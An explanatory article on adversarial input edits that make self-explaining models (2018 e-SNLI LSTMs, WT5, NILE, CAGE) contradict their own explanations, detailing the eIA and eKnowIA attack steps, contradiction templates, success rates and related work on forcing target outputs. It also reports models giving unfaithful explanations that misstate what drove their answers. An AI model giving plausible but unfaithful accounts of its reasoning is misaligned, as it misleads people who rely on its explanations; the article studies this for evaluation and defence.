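# Adversarial input edits that make self-explaining models contradict their own predictions

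## What does it mean for a model's explanation to contradict its prediction?

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model that gives both a prediction and a reason for it. The reason is usually a sentence or two, which researchers call a natural language explanation or a free-text rationale. Researchers have built such models to answer questions about texts and images and to explain the decisions of self-driving cars, and a large language model becomes one when a user asks it for its reasons. The prediction and the reason can disagree. A model can also give opposite reasons for an input and a reworded version of it, or change its answer when someone adds a word and then give a reason that doesn't mention that word. Researchers look for these failures with adversarial edits, which are changes to the input chosen to provoke them.

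Much of this research uses a task called natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The correct label is contradiction, and the human-written explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

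That example comes from e-SNLI, a dataset that adds written explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has roughly 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. According to *NILE* (2020), a paper on a later self-explaining model, SNLI's premises came from image captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels. Camburu and colleagues then paid other crowd workers to explain the labels. Given a pair and its correct label, each worker highlighted the words that determined the label and wrote an explanation using at least half of them. The training pairs got one explanation each and the test pairs three. The researchers graded a random sample of 1,000 and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was about twice as high on entailment pairs, where workers often gave only one of several arguments needed to justify the label.

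Two other datasets recur in this literature. CoS-E adds explanations to multiple-choice questions about common sense, and VQA-X adds them to questions about images. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis (Camburu, 2020), surveys VQA-X among other datasets.

An older kind of explanation, the extractive rationale, consists only of words that the model selects from the input. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni et al., 2023) treats extraction and free writing as the field's two main branches. Extraction works poorly on tasks like NLI because the deciding step is often missing from the input. For example, if a premise mentions a woman and a child and the hypothesis mentions a mother and her daughter, no selection of words states that a woman with a child need not be the child's mother.

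### Three kinds of failure

In an invented example, the premise is "A boy bites into an apple at a bus stop" and the hypothesis is "A boy is eating fruit". A sound model outputs "entailment" and explains that an apple is a fruit.

In an **explanation-answer mismatch**, the explanation supports a different answer from the one the model gives on the same input, so a reader can spot the problem from the output alone. For example, the model outputs "contradiction" for this pair but explains that an apple is a fruit.

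A **cross-input contradiction** occurs when a model gives contradictory explanations for two inputs that share a context, such as the same premise. For the hypothesis "A boy is eating fruit", the model outputs "entailment, because an apple is a fruit". For "The boy has some fruit", with the same premise, it outputs "contradiction, because an apple is not a fruit". Each explanation fits its answer, so a user who sees only one output has no sign of a conflict. The shared context matters because many explanations describe a particular scene. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" contradict each other only if they refer to the same picture. Conflicting explanations about general knowledge, such as whether an apple is a fruit, contradict each other whatever the inputs are.

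An **omitted cause** occurs when an edit changes the model's prediction, which researchers call a label flip, but the explanation does not mention the edit. For example, inserting "quietly" changes the hypothesis to "A boy is quietly eating fruit". The model switches from "entailment" to "neutral" and explains that a single bite does not mean he is eating. This explanation is consistent with the new label and does not conflict with the earlier explanation about apples, but it does not mention "quietly", the only word that changed.

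The literature does not use separate names for these kinds of contradiction. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) uses "inconsistent explanations" for explanations that contradict each other across inputs. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation "unfaithful" if it omits the cause of a label flip. "Unfaithful" can also mean that a model's answer does not match its written reasoning. In one test, researchers plant an arithmetic error in the reasoning and count the model as unfaithful if its final answer ignores the error. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes that test and several others, and proposes calling them all tests of self-consistency. Two papers can therefore both report a rate of "inconsistency"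 or "unfaithfulness" but count different things.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. An explanation can have either one without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing them is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the model's explanation for its real grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

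SNLI shows how an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Some words in its hypotheses help predict the label: "sleeping" and "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions, "outdoors" and "animal" mostly in entailments. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that never saw the premise still got 67% of the labels right. Suppose a self-explaining model outputs "contradiction" only because the hypothesis contains "sleeping", then explains that a man cannot sleep while he rides a bicycle. The explanation is plausible, and correct as an argument about the two sentences, but it is unfaithful because the bicycle played no part in the prediction. Training on human explanations does little to prevent this, since it rewards a model for giving reasons that resemble the ones people gave.

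Nobody can check an explanation's faithfulness just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also expect almost any method to fail on some input, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that published criteria can produce different rankings of the same explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on large language models, adds that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision, and concludes that existing tests do not suit such explanations.

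Some evidence on current models is encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could better predict a language model's behavior when they saw its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model in the main comparison, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This partial improvement fits the view that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since an explanation can be informative about a model and still omit the word that flipped its answer.

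### How the order of output limits the contradictions

Which of the three failures a model can produce depends partly on whether it is built to give the prediction first (predict-then-explain) or the explanation first (explain-then-predict). Camburu and colleagues built one model of each kind in 2018.

Their predict-then-explain model is a single joint network. It encodes the premise and the hypothesis as a list of numbers, from which a classifier computes the label. A text generator then takes the same list, with the label as its first word, and writes the explanation. The two parts train together on a weighted sum of their errors,

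$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on the label; the researchers settled on 0.6. The model got 83.96% of the test labels right, practically the same as the 84.01% of a network without explanations. Its explanations were much weaker. Among the first 100 test pairs, and counting only those with a correct label, 34.68% of the explanations were correct. In the thesis, Camburu notes that the generator has no access to the inner workings of the classifier. It receives the verdict and has to write something to go with it.

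The explain-then-predict model consists of two separately trained networks. The first reads the premise and hypothesis and writes an explanation, and the second predicts a label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy was slightly lower than in the model that predicts first, at 81.71% in the better of two versions, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64.27%. The order of output does not account for all of that rise. The researchers had tuned the predict-first model for label accuracy and this one for its explanations, and the better version also used attention, which lets the generator refer back to individual words. Without attention, the share was 49.8%.

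In the second design, a mismatch on a single input should be rare because the second network predicts the label from the explanation. It would output "contradiction" for "an apple is a fruit" only if it misinterpreted the sentence. Camburu and colleagues found that such a network recovered the right label from the explanation alone 96.83% of the time on the SNLI test set. The remaining errors may not all be misinterpretations, because some explanations support two labels. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

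The figure is high partly because Camburu and colleagues had asked their crowd workers for explanations that make sense on their own. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, repeated the measurement with T5, a newer and stronger text model, on human-written explanations from both datasets:

| Dataset | Right answer from the explanation alone | Right answer from the explanation and the input |
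|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 98.72% |
| CoS-E, three options | 84.84% | 90.42% |
| CoS-E, five options | 68.63% | 80.84% |

One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while they eat a hamburger with friends. The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A network that receives the explanation and the options but not the question has to guess the question. In such cases, a reader who knows the question may well find that a two-stage model's explanation does not support its answer. Protection against mismatches therefore depends on the dataset as well as the design.

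It also covers only one input at a time. In the two-stage design, the first network can still write "an apple is a fruit" for one hypothesis and "an apple is not a fruit" for the next. The second network's label follows the explanation, so a contradiction across inputs will usually flip the label too. The explanation can also omit a cause of the prediction, because a word in the hypothesis can push the first network towards a different explanation without appearing in it.

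The order of output and the number of networks are separate choices. Atanasova and colleagues tested all four combinations of one joint model or two separate models, with explanations that did or did not depend on the label. In one combination, an explainer writes a reason for every possible label, and a predictor scores each label given its reason and picks the most probable, which fits neither order neatly. Unlike the label network of 2018, the predictors in their two-model versions also read the original input, so they can choose a label without relying on the explanation. No combination was consistently more faithful than the others across their tests.

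A large language model is a joint model, and its prompt determines whether it writes the explanation or the answer first. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this as a form of explanation. The model still has the question as input when it writes its answer, and the answer need not follow from the reasoning. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey, reserves the term "explain-then-predict" for systems whose prediction rests on the explanation alone, which excludes chain-of-thought. If the term covers any model that writes its explanation first, chain-of-thought qualifies, but it lacks the protection against mismatches that comes from basing the prediction only on the explanation.

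### What the first attack looked for

*Make Up Your Mind!*, published at a computational linguistics conference in 2020, introduced the first attack in this literature. It targeted the two-stage model of 2018 and searched for cross-input contradictions. The attack kept the premise fixed and allowed changes of any size to the hypothesis, as long as the result was a realistic sentence for the task. Camburu and colleagues accepted that the changes could also produce wrong labels, though that was not the goal.

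Their opening example shows that a model can contradict itself without predicting a wrong label. Asked "Is there an animal in the image?", the model answers yes, because there is a dog. Asked "Can you see a Husky in the image?" about the same picture, it answers no, because there is no dog. If the picture shows a poodle, both answers are right and only the second reason is false.

Small edits that flip the label were introduced by a different test, in which Atanasova and colleagues (2023) inserted a few words into an input and counted a failure only if the prediction changed and the explanation left out the inserted words. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) presented a faster version of the 2020 attack and kept its aim, counting contradictory explanations whether or not the label changed.

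## How did the first attack make a model contradict itself?

In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2020) took an explanation that the model had already given, wrote sentences that contradict it, and then looked for a hypothesis that would lead the model to produce one of those sentences. This reverses the approach of rewording a hypothesis many times and reading the explanation for each version. Jang and colleagues later named the attack eIA, short for "explanation Inconsistency Attack".

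### The steps of the attack

The attack splits each input $x$ into a context $x_c$, which stays fixed, and a variable part $x_v$, which it may replace. For a question about a picture, the context is the picture and the variable part is the question. For NLI, they are the premise and the hypothesis. Most explanations in e-SNLI state only general knowledge, so denying one contradicts it whatever the premise is. The attack could therefore replace the premise as well, but the researchers left that extension for later work.

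The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Train a reverse explainer, a network that receives a context and an explanation and writes a variable part to go with them. For NLI, it reads a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis.
2. Run the target model on a test input and record its explanation $e$.
3. Build a set $I_e$ of statements that contradict $e$.
4. Give the reverse explainer the original premise together with each statement in $I_e$. It writes a new hypothesis each time.
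5. Run the target model on the premise and each new hypothesis.
6. Compare each new explanation with the statements in $I_e$. If it is identical to one of them, the attack has found a contradiction.

The reverse explainer only generates hypotheses. A contradiction counts only if the target model writes a contradictory sentence in step 5. The attack succeeds if the new explanation matches any statement in $I_e$, not just the one used to generate the hypothesis.

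The attack does not check that a new hypothesis is realistic for the task. The researchers relied on the reverse explainer to write realistic hypotheses, because it was trained on examples written by people and tended to write similar ones.

### The target model and the reverse explainer

The attack targeted the better of the two explain-then-predict models from 2018, in which one network writes an explanation and a second predicts the label from that explanation alone. The second network was 96.83% accurate when given human-written explanations. Both networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older type that processes a sentence one word at a time. Camburu and colleagues had judged only about two thirds of the model's explanations correct among the examples it labeled correctly, so the attack sometimes starts from an explanation that is already false.

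The reverse explainer has the same design as the network that writes the explanations, but different inputs and outputs. On test data, it reproduced the original hypothesis word for word 32.78% of the time. This measure is strict because many hypotheses can share an explanation. For example, "A dog is an animal" would explain why a picture of a dog in a park entails both "An animal is in the park" and "There is an animal outside". If the dataset has the first hypothesis and the reverse explainer writes the second, the result counts as a miss, but it may work just as well for the attack.

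The reverse explainer also has to handle many contradictory statements that are ungrammatical. Camburu reports in the thesis that the explainer still wrote sensible hypotheses from them, and attributes this to its training, in which the output hypotheses were written by humans.

### Building statements that contradict an explanation

The researchers used two methods to fill the set $I_e$. The simpler one removes "not" or "n't" from an explanation, so "Snowboarding is not done outside" becomes "Snowboarding is done outside". An explanation with several negations yields several statements, each with one negation removed. The attack never adds a negation, because inserting "not" by rule can make a sentence ungrammatical.

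The other method uses the repetitive style of the explanations in e-SNLI. Nobody asked the crowd workers to follow a pattern, but their explanations fell into a few forms that differ by label. Workers often explained an entailment with "X implies Y", a neutral pair with "Just because X, doesn't mean Y", and a contradiction with "One cannot X and Y simultaneously". The researchers read through the dataset and listed the common forms by hand, 13 for entailment, six for neutral and nine for contradiction, some with several variants. The attack finds the form an explanation follows and puts its X and Y into the forms for the other two labels. For instance, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".

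The researchers' worked example starts from the premise "A dog is in the park" and the hypothesis "An animal is in the park". Suppose the model answers "entailment" and explains, "Dog is a type of animal." This sentence has no negation to delete, but it fits the entailment template "X is a type of Y", with X = "dog" and Y = "animal". The attack now fills in the neutral and contradiction templates, including these:

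| Label of the template | Template | Resulting statement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | not every X is Y | not every dog is animal |
| Neutral | X is not necessarily Y | dog is not necessarily animal |
| Contradiction | X is not Y | dog is not animal |
| Contradiction | X is the opposite of Y | dog is the opposite of animal |
| Contradiction | X and Y are different | dog and animal are different |

This one explanation produces roughly sixty statements when every variant is written out, such as "is" or "are" and "cannot" or "can not". The reverse explainer receives each statement with the premise "A dog is in the park" and writes a hypothesis. The target model then explains its answer to each hypothesis. If one of its explanations is one of these statements, the model has contradicted its statement that a dog is a type of animal.

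The model would rarely generate many of the sixty sentences. Including them uses computing time but does no other harm, since one match is enough. Together, the two methods covered all but 2.6% of test instances. The explanations for those instances had neither a negation nor a recognizable template, and the researchers discarded them.

The template method of Camburu and colleagues assumes that moving X and Y from one label's template to another's always creates a contradiction, because the labels exclude one another. This holds when one of the labels is entailment, since "a dog is an animal" and "not every dog is an animal" cannot both be true. It is doubtful when the labels are neutral and contradiction. For the explanation "A man is not a woman", the method would generate "not every man is a woman" as a contradiction, even though both sentences are true. The second suggests that some men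 are women, so a reader might still find the pair odd, but the two are logically consistent. In all eight pairs that the researchers published, one explanation has the form of an entailment, so the problem does not affect them.

Jang and colleagues object to the templates for other reasons. Someone has to compile them by hand for each new dataset, and they miss contradictions made by changing vocabulary, such as replacing a word with its antonym. Camburu and colleagues had already suggested antonym replacement as a possible rule. In their self-driving car example, replacing "green light" with "red light" could yield "The car accelerates because there is a red light." They did not use such rules in their NLI experiment.

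### A contradiction about snowboarding

One of the published pairs has the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair". For the original hypothesis, "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside." The template "X is not Y" turns this explanation into "snowboarding is not done outside". The attack then found the hypothesis "The guy is outside", for which the model predicted contradiction and explained, "Snowboarding is not done outside."

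The new hypothesis makes the same claim as the old one but leaves out the snow, so it is, if anything, easier to label. The correct label is still entailment, so the model has mislabelled the pair as well as contradicted itself. The error follows from the two-stage design, because the second network predicts "contradiction" when it is given an explanation that snowboarding is not done outside. The label changed in all eight published pairs.

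The original and new hypotheses in the snowboarding example are similar, but in other examples they differ widely. In one, the premise describes two women and a man who are eating and drinking. The original hypothesis was "Three women are shopping at the mall", which the model labeled a contradiction, with the explanation that there are either two women and a man or three women. The new hypothesis was "Three women are sitting down eating", and the new explanation was "Two women and a man are three women." This explanation is false and contradicts the earlier one. It also supports entailment, but the model's label was neutral. The two-stage design makes such mismatches between explanation and label rare but does not rule them out.

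The original explanation can be the worse of the two. For a premise about a biker riding through a forest, the model correctly labelled "Man riding motorcycle on highway" a contradiction, but its explanation was "Biker and man are different", which left out the obvious conflict between a forest and a highway. For "A man rides his bike through the forest", its explanation was then that a biker is a man, which is a common assumption, though the premise does not state the biker's sex. The attack exposed a bad reason for a correct label, which a test of label accuracy would have missed.

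Camburu and colleagues conclude that such a pair means either that at least one of the explanations doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, or that the model reached at least one of the answers by a faulty process. They did not try to find out which. In their example of a picture with a dog in it, a model might detect the dog when processing one question but not another. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in the model's image recognition. With the snowboarding pair, the explanation did determine the label, because the second network had no other input. A faulty decision was therefore at least part of the problem, but this doesn't explain why the first network generated the sentence.

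### Why it is hard to force a whole sentence

Most earlier attacks on language models had easier goals. An attacker who wants to change an NLI label has two wrong labels to aim for, while one who wants a specific explanation has to make the model produce every word in the right order. The target model has a vocabulary of about 12,000 words, so a five-word explanation is one of roughly $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ possible sequences, nearly all nonsense.

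In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) edited the input of a summarization model so that chosen keywords would appear anywhere in its summary. On one collection of news documents, they succeeded 99.6% of the time with one keyword, 87.8% with two and 37.4% with three. The number of changed words per input also rose, from about two to about nine, in inputs that averaged 36 words. The success rate fell less in translation, where it was still 69.6% with three keywords. *Seq2Sick* concludes that turning the whole output into a particular sentence is harder, and that a model may be unable to produce some sentences at all.

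Later work on larger models had the same difficulty. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, searched for prompts that would make the language models GPT-2 and GPT-J output an exact preset phrase. They compared three search methods on toxic phrases from online comments. For phrases of three tokens (words or pieces of words), every method failed more often than it succeeded, though some of those phrases may be unreachable from any prompt. Among phrases that at least one search had reached, the best method succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-2.

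A related problem is to recover the exact input that produced a given output. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) reports that no existing method does this reliably from the output text, and that some of the inputs these methods propose don't reproduce the output. The paper's own search method, which has full access to the model, recovered 16.7% of random inputs of up to three tokens from a hundred tokens of output text, because the text alone carries too little information to identify the input. It recovered 94.1% when it also had the probabilities that the model gave to every possible token.

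eIA's task is easier in several respects. It can use any realistic hypothesis that has the desired effect, not just the original input, and there are dozens of target sentences to choose from. Unlike phrases from toxic comments, these sentences also resemble what the model was trained to write, since people explained thousands of pairs with forms like "X is not Y". Camburu and colleagues trained the reverse explainer once and then used it to generate a single guess per statement, rather than searching word by word for each target.

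The closest forerunner looked for contradictions between labels. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, started from rules that any NLI model should obey. One rule holds that if a sentence $s_1$ contradicts a sentence $s_2$, then $s_2$ also contradicts $s_1$. They measured how badly a model broke this rule with the quantity

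$$\max\big(0,\; p(\text{contradiction} \mid s_1, s_2) - p(\text{contradiction} \mid s_2, s_1)\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label when it reads the two sentences in that order. They then made small changes to the sentences, such as replacing a word or removing a phrase, to push the quantity up, and used a language model to screen out implausible text. Minervini is also an author of the 2020 attack, and that paper lists the limits of the earlier method for its own purpose. It has to generate and test a large number of variations, the variations can be ungrammatical, and it offers no way of steering a model towards a particular sentence.

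### From 1,044 pairs to 4.51%

Camburu and colleagues ran the attack on all 9,824 instances of the SNLI test set and found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations. Only 540 of these pairs were distinct, because different hypotheses can produce the same explanation. On average, 1.93 hypotheses led to each distinct pair. Each of these hypotheses is a valid adversarial input, but those that lead to the same pair reveal the same contradiction.

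The researchers then read a random sample of 100 of the 540 and judged whether the new hypothesis was realistic for its premise. It was in 82 cases. Most of the others failed because a word appeared twice, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training". They applied the 82% to the whole set and divided by the number of test instances:

$$540 \times 0.82 \approx 443, \qquad \frac{443}{9{,}824} \approx 4.51\%.$$

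The 443 is therefore an estimate rather than a checked count. With a sample of 100, the true share of realistic hypotheses could plausibly be between 73% and 88%, which would put the result between about 4.0% and 4.9%.

Camburu and colleagues call the 4.51% a success rate, but that term usually means the share of test instances on which an attack finds at least one contradiction. Their numerator counts distinct pairs of explanations, so an instance that leads to two different contradictory explanations counts twice, and two instances that lead to the same pair count only once. The figure may be close to the usual success rate, but calculating one from the other requires the underlying data, which matters for comparisons with later studies.

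The 4.51% figure probably understates how often this model can contradict itself. The string comparison misses contradictions whose wording differs too much from the templates' output. For example, if the set contains "dog is not animal" and the model writes that dogs are no animals, the attack records a failure. The comparison seems to have been slightly looser than an exact match, because one published pair of explanations is "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" and "A man is a prisoner", and the templates alone would have kept "the man". But it evidently did not cover paraphrases. The reverse explainer also made only one attempt per statement, and the researchers describe the attack as simple and under-optimized. However, some pairs of neutral and contradiction explanations may not really conflict, which would inflate the figure. The researchers checked whether the hypotheses were realistic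 but report no separate check of whether the explanations conflicted.

Camburu and colleagues found the result alarming for a model trained on about 570,000 examples. The size of the training set is perhaps less reassuring than it sounds, because training never compared one explanation with another. The network learned to imitate a human explanation for each pair of sentences separately, with no penalty if one explanation stated a general fact and another denied it.

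### Searching by hand

The researchers also tested whether a person could find such contradictions just by reading the model's explanations. They tried three times and found none.

They began by reading the first 50 instances of the test set. These covered varied subjects, which made a contradiction unlikely, so they then grouped explanations by subject. They chose "woman", "snowboarding" and "prisoner" because the attack had already found contradictions about all three. "Woman" appeared in the explanations of 1,150 test instances, of which they read a random 20. "Snowboarding" appeared in 16, and they found no contradiction among them. "Prisoner" appeared in only one, so reading the test set could not have uncovered the contradiction about prisoners.

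For their last attempt, Camburu and colleagues borrowed a few difficult inputs from *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel, 2018), which swapped related words between premise and hypothesis. For example, the premise "A swan is above water" entails the hypothesis "A bird is above water", but after the swap the correct label is neutral. Such swaps had made three other NLI models mislabel inputs. Swapping a general term with a more specific one reduced the strongest model's accuracy from 89.8% to 64.8%, and to 31.5% on inputs where the swap changed the correct label. The self-explaining model handled the examples Camburu and colleagues tried. It explained one version with "A swan is a bird" and the other with "Not all birds are a swan", which are both true. It was equally consistent on an example about toddlers and children.

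In the thesis, Camburu takes the three attempts as a sign that the model does not contradict itself frequently. They support that conclusion, since 50 explanations or a group of 16 on one subject would probably have contained a contradiction if contradictions were common. But they reveal little about how rare contradictions are, because a contradiction involves two explanations and the number of possible pairs grows quickly. The 1,150 explanations about women form about 660,000 pairs, and a sample of 20 contains only 190 of them. Even if 1,000 of the 660,000 pairs were contradictory, a reader of 20 random explanations would most likely see none.

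Contradictions about a particular scene are also hard to find in ordinary data. SNLI pairs each premise with only three hypotheses, one per label, and these tend to make different claims and call for different explanations. Any user might have typed "The guy is outside", but the test set contained only the version with the snow.

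## Does the attack work on stronger models?

The model that Camburu and colleagues attacked dates from 2018. Jang and colleagues tested three newer self-explaining models in 2023 and found contradictions in all of them. On one model they ran both the original attack, eIA, and their own version, eKnowIA ("explanations Knowledge-grounded Inconsistency Attack"). eKnowIA found contradictions on almost six times as many test instances as eIA, and took 40 minutes instead of ten days.

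### The three models

All three models build on language models pretrained on large amounts of general text. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) introduced WT5, short for "Why, T5?", in *WT5?!*. They trained T5 to write a label, then the word "explanation" and a reason, so WT5 is a predict-then-explain model. Jang and colleagues used the "base" size, with 220 million parameters. It labeled 90.6% of the e-SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 81.71% for the 2018 model.

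NILE has three text generators, each trained on the explanations for one label. Each generator writes an explanation supporting its label, and another network uses the three explanations, the premise and the hypothesis to pick a label. *NILE* presents this design partly as a response to eIA. It argues that the 2018 model's first network must determine the label before it can write a suitable explanation. Because the form of e-SNLI explanations differs by label, the second network can then infer the label from the form and ignore the content. The paper cites eIA's contradictions in support of this view.

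CAGE answers the multiple-choice questions of CoS-E. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained one language model to write an explanation from the question and its options, and a second to choose an option from the question, options and explanation. They reported 72.6% accuracy on the validation questions. The version that Jang and colleagues attacked reached only 61.4%, so it may be weaker than the original.

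### What eKnowIA changes

eKnowIA follows the same steps as eIA but writes the contradictory statements differently. Instead of filling in templates, it edits the explanation with three rules:

- It removes a negation, as eIA does, or adds one. It adds "not" only to sentences of the form "A is B" or "A has B", where the result should be grammatical.
- It replaces one adjective or adverb with its antonym, so "Hussars are professional riders" becomes "Hussars are amateur riders".
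- It replaces a noun at the end of the sentence with an unrelated one, so "A water buffalo is an animal" becomes "A water buffalo is a plant". It leaves other nouns alone because the software that identifies parts of speech sometimes made mistakes in the middle of a sentence.

eKnowIA takes its replacement words from ConceptNet, a knowledge base that links words and phrases through named relations. It uses two of the 36 core relations described in *ConceptNet 5.5* (2016), Antonym and DistinctFrom. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) reproduces their definitions. Antonyms are opposites in some relevant way, and if A is distinct from B, then something that is A is not B.

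Some entries in ConceptNet don't fit these definitions. It lists "man" as an antonym of "person" and "flower" as distinct from "plant", so eKnowIA could have counted "The rider is a man" and "The rider is a person" as a contradiction. Jang and colleagues read a random sample of 3,000 detected contradictions, found a handful of such entries and excluded them from the attack. They also discarded pairs in which both explanations contain a negation, because both can be true. For example, the noun rule can turn "A dog is not a car" into "A dog is not a bike".

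### A dirt bike that is not a motorbike

Jang and colleagues illustrate the attack with the premise "A man is riding his dirt bike through the air in the desert". For the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", WT5-base predicted entailment and explained, "A dirt bike is a motorbike." The explanation has the form "A is B", so the negation rule produces "A dirt bike is not a motorbike." The reverse explainer took the premise and this negated statement and generated the hypothesis "The man is riding a motorbike". WT5-base then predicted contradiction and explained, "A dirt bike is not a motorbike."

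The two hypotheses mean nearly the same thing, and entailment is the right label for both. In the snowboarding example from the first attack, the false explanation produced the wrong label. But WT5-base writes its label first, so it may have predicted "contradiction" for an unrelated reason and then written the kind of sentence that usually follows that label.

In other contradictions, the predicted label stayed the same. In the water buffalo example, the premise describes two people using the animal to cultivate a field. For the hypothesis "Two people are outside with animals", WT5-base predicted entailment because a water buffalo is an animal. For "Two people are using a plant", it again predicted entailment, because "A water buffalo is a plant." The label should have changed, but the model made up a fact to support the new hypothesis. The label stayed the same in four of the eight e-SNLI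 pairs published for the undefended models, but changed in all eight pairs published for the 2018 model.

Jang and colleagues observe that the contradictions usually go against common sense, and link this to the factual errors that pretrained language models are known to make. But missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because WT5-base stated the correct fact about the water buffalo when given the original hypothesis.

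### Success rate and hit rate

Jang and colleagues report two measures:

$$S_r = \frac{N_c}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}|}, \qquad H_r = \frac{|\mathcal{I}_s|}{|\mathcal{I}_e|}.$$

The success rate $S_r$ is the number of test instances with at least one contradiction, $N_c$, divided by the size of the test set. The hit rate $H_r$ is the number of contradictory statements that the model actually produced, divided by the number that the attack proposed. The two attacks compare as follows on WT5-base:

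| Dataset | Attack | Time | Success rate | Hits / statements proposed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | eIA | 10 days | 2.19% | 384 / 24 million | 0.0016% |
| e-SNLI | eKnowIA | 40 minutes | 12.88% | 1,494 / 88,000 | 1.70% |
| CoS-E | eIA | 2.5 days | 0.32% | 5 / 5 million | 0.0001% |
| CoS-E | eKnowIA | 5 minutes | 0.95% | 13 / 11,000 | 0.12% |

eIA found contradictions in about 215 (2.19%) of the 9,824 e-SNLI test instances, and eKnowIA found them in about 1,265 (12.88%). eIA proposed roughly 2,400 statements per explanation, most of which the model would never write, while eKnowIA proposed about nine. The hit rate per statement rose about a thousandfold with the same model, so that rate mostly reflects how well an attack chooses its statements. The 2.19% was therefore a poor estimate of how often WT5-base can contradict itself, and the 12.88% may be too, since a better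 attack could find more.

Jang and colleagues corrected the e-SNLI figures for unnatural hypotheses. They read 50 of the new hypotheses for each model and scaled the results by the share that seemed natural, which was 84% for WT5-base and 80% for NILE.

eIA's success rate on WT5-base is about half of the 4.51% that Camburu and colleagues reported for the 2018 model, which might suggest that the newer model is more consistent. But the 4.51% counts distinct contradictory pairs, not instances. For WT5-base, the closest equivalent is 384 hits divided by 9,824 instances, or 3.9%. The attack had also changed, because Jang and colleagues built their reverse explainer on T5. These figures are therefore weak evidence that consistency improved between the two models.

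### Results for NILE, CAGE and WT5-base

The table below gives eKnowIA's results for the models without the defence that Jang and colleagues also propose. The last column is the average score, from 0 to 1, that human raters gave the explanations.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Success rate | Hit rate | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | NILE | 90.7% | 3.13% | 2.27% | 0.80 |
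| e-SNLI | WT5-base | 90.6% | 12.88% | 1.70% | 0.76 |
| CoS-E | CAGE | 61.4% | 0.42% | 0.06% | 0.43 |
| CoS-E | WT5-base | 65.1% | 0.95% | 0.12% | 0.55 |

On e-SNLI, the attack succeeded against WT5-base four times as often as against NILE, although a larger share of its proposed statements worked against NILE. It probably succeeded less often against NILE because it had fewer statements to try. NILE's success rate corresponds to about 307 instances. If each had 1.2 hits on average, as with WT5-base, the total would be about 360 hits. At NILE's hit rate of 2.27%, that would imply around 16,000 proposed statements, less than a fifth of the 88,000 for WT5-base. The paper does not give NILE's actual count. If this estimate is roughly right, NILE's low success rate is partly due to explanations that the three rules could seldom edit, which makes it weaker evidence that NILE is consistent.

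The CoS-E rates are much lower, but the attack can also change less of the input there. It replaces only the two wrong options and keeps the question and the correct answer, because a question without its correct answer would be unfair. For example, one question asks what would kill you first on the surface of the sun, with the options "heat", "light" and "life on earth". CAGE chose "heat" and explained that the sun produces heat and light. After the attack changed the wrong options to "light" and "darkness", CAGE chose "heat" again but explained that "the sun produces heat and darkness".

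The fixed answer is the one the dataset marks as correct, which may not be the one the model chose. When asked where crabs live, WT5-base picked "bodies of water", but the dataset's answer was "saltwater". The attack replaced "bodies of water" with "bodies of earth", and the model picked that and explained that crabs live in bodies of earth.

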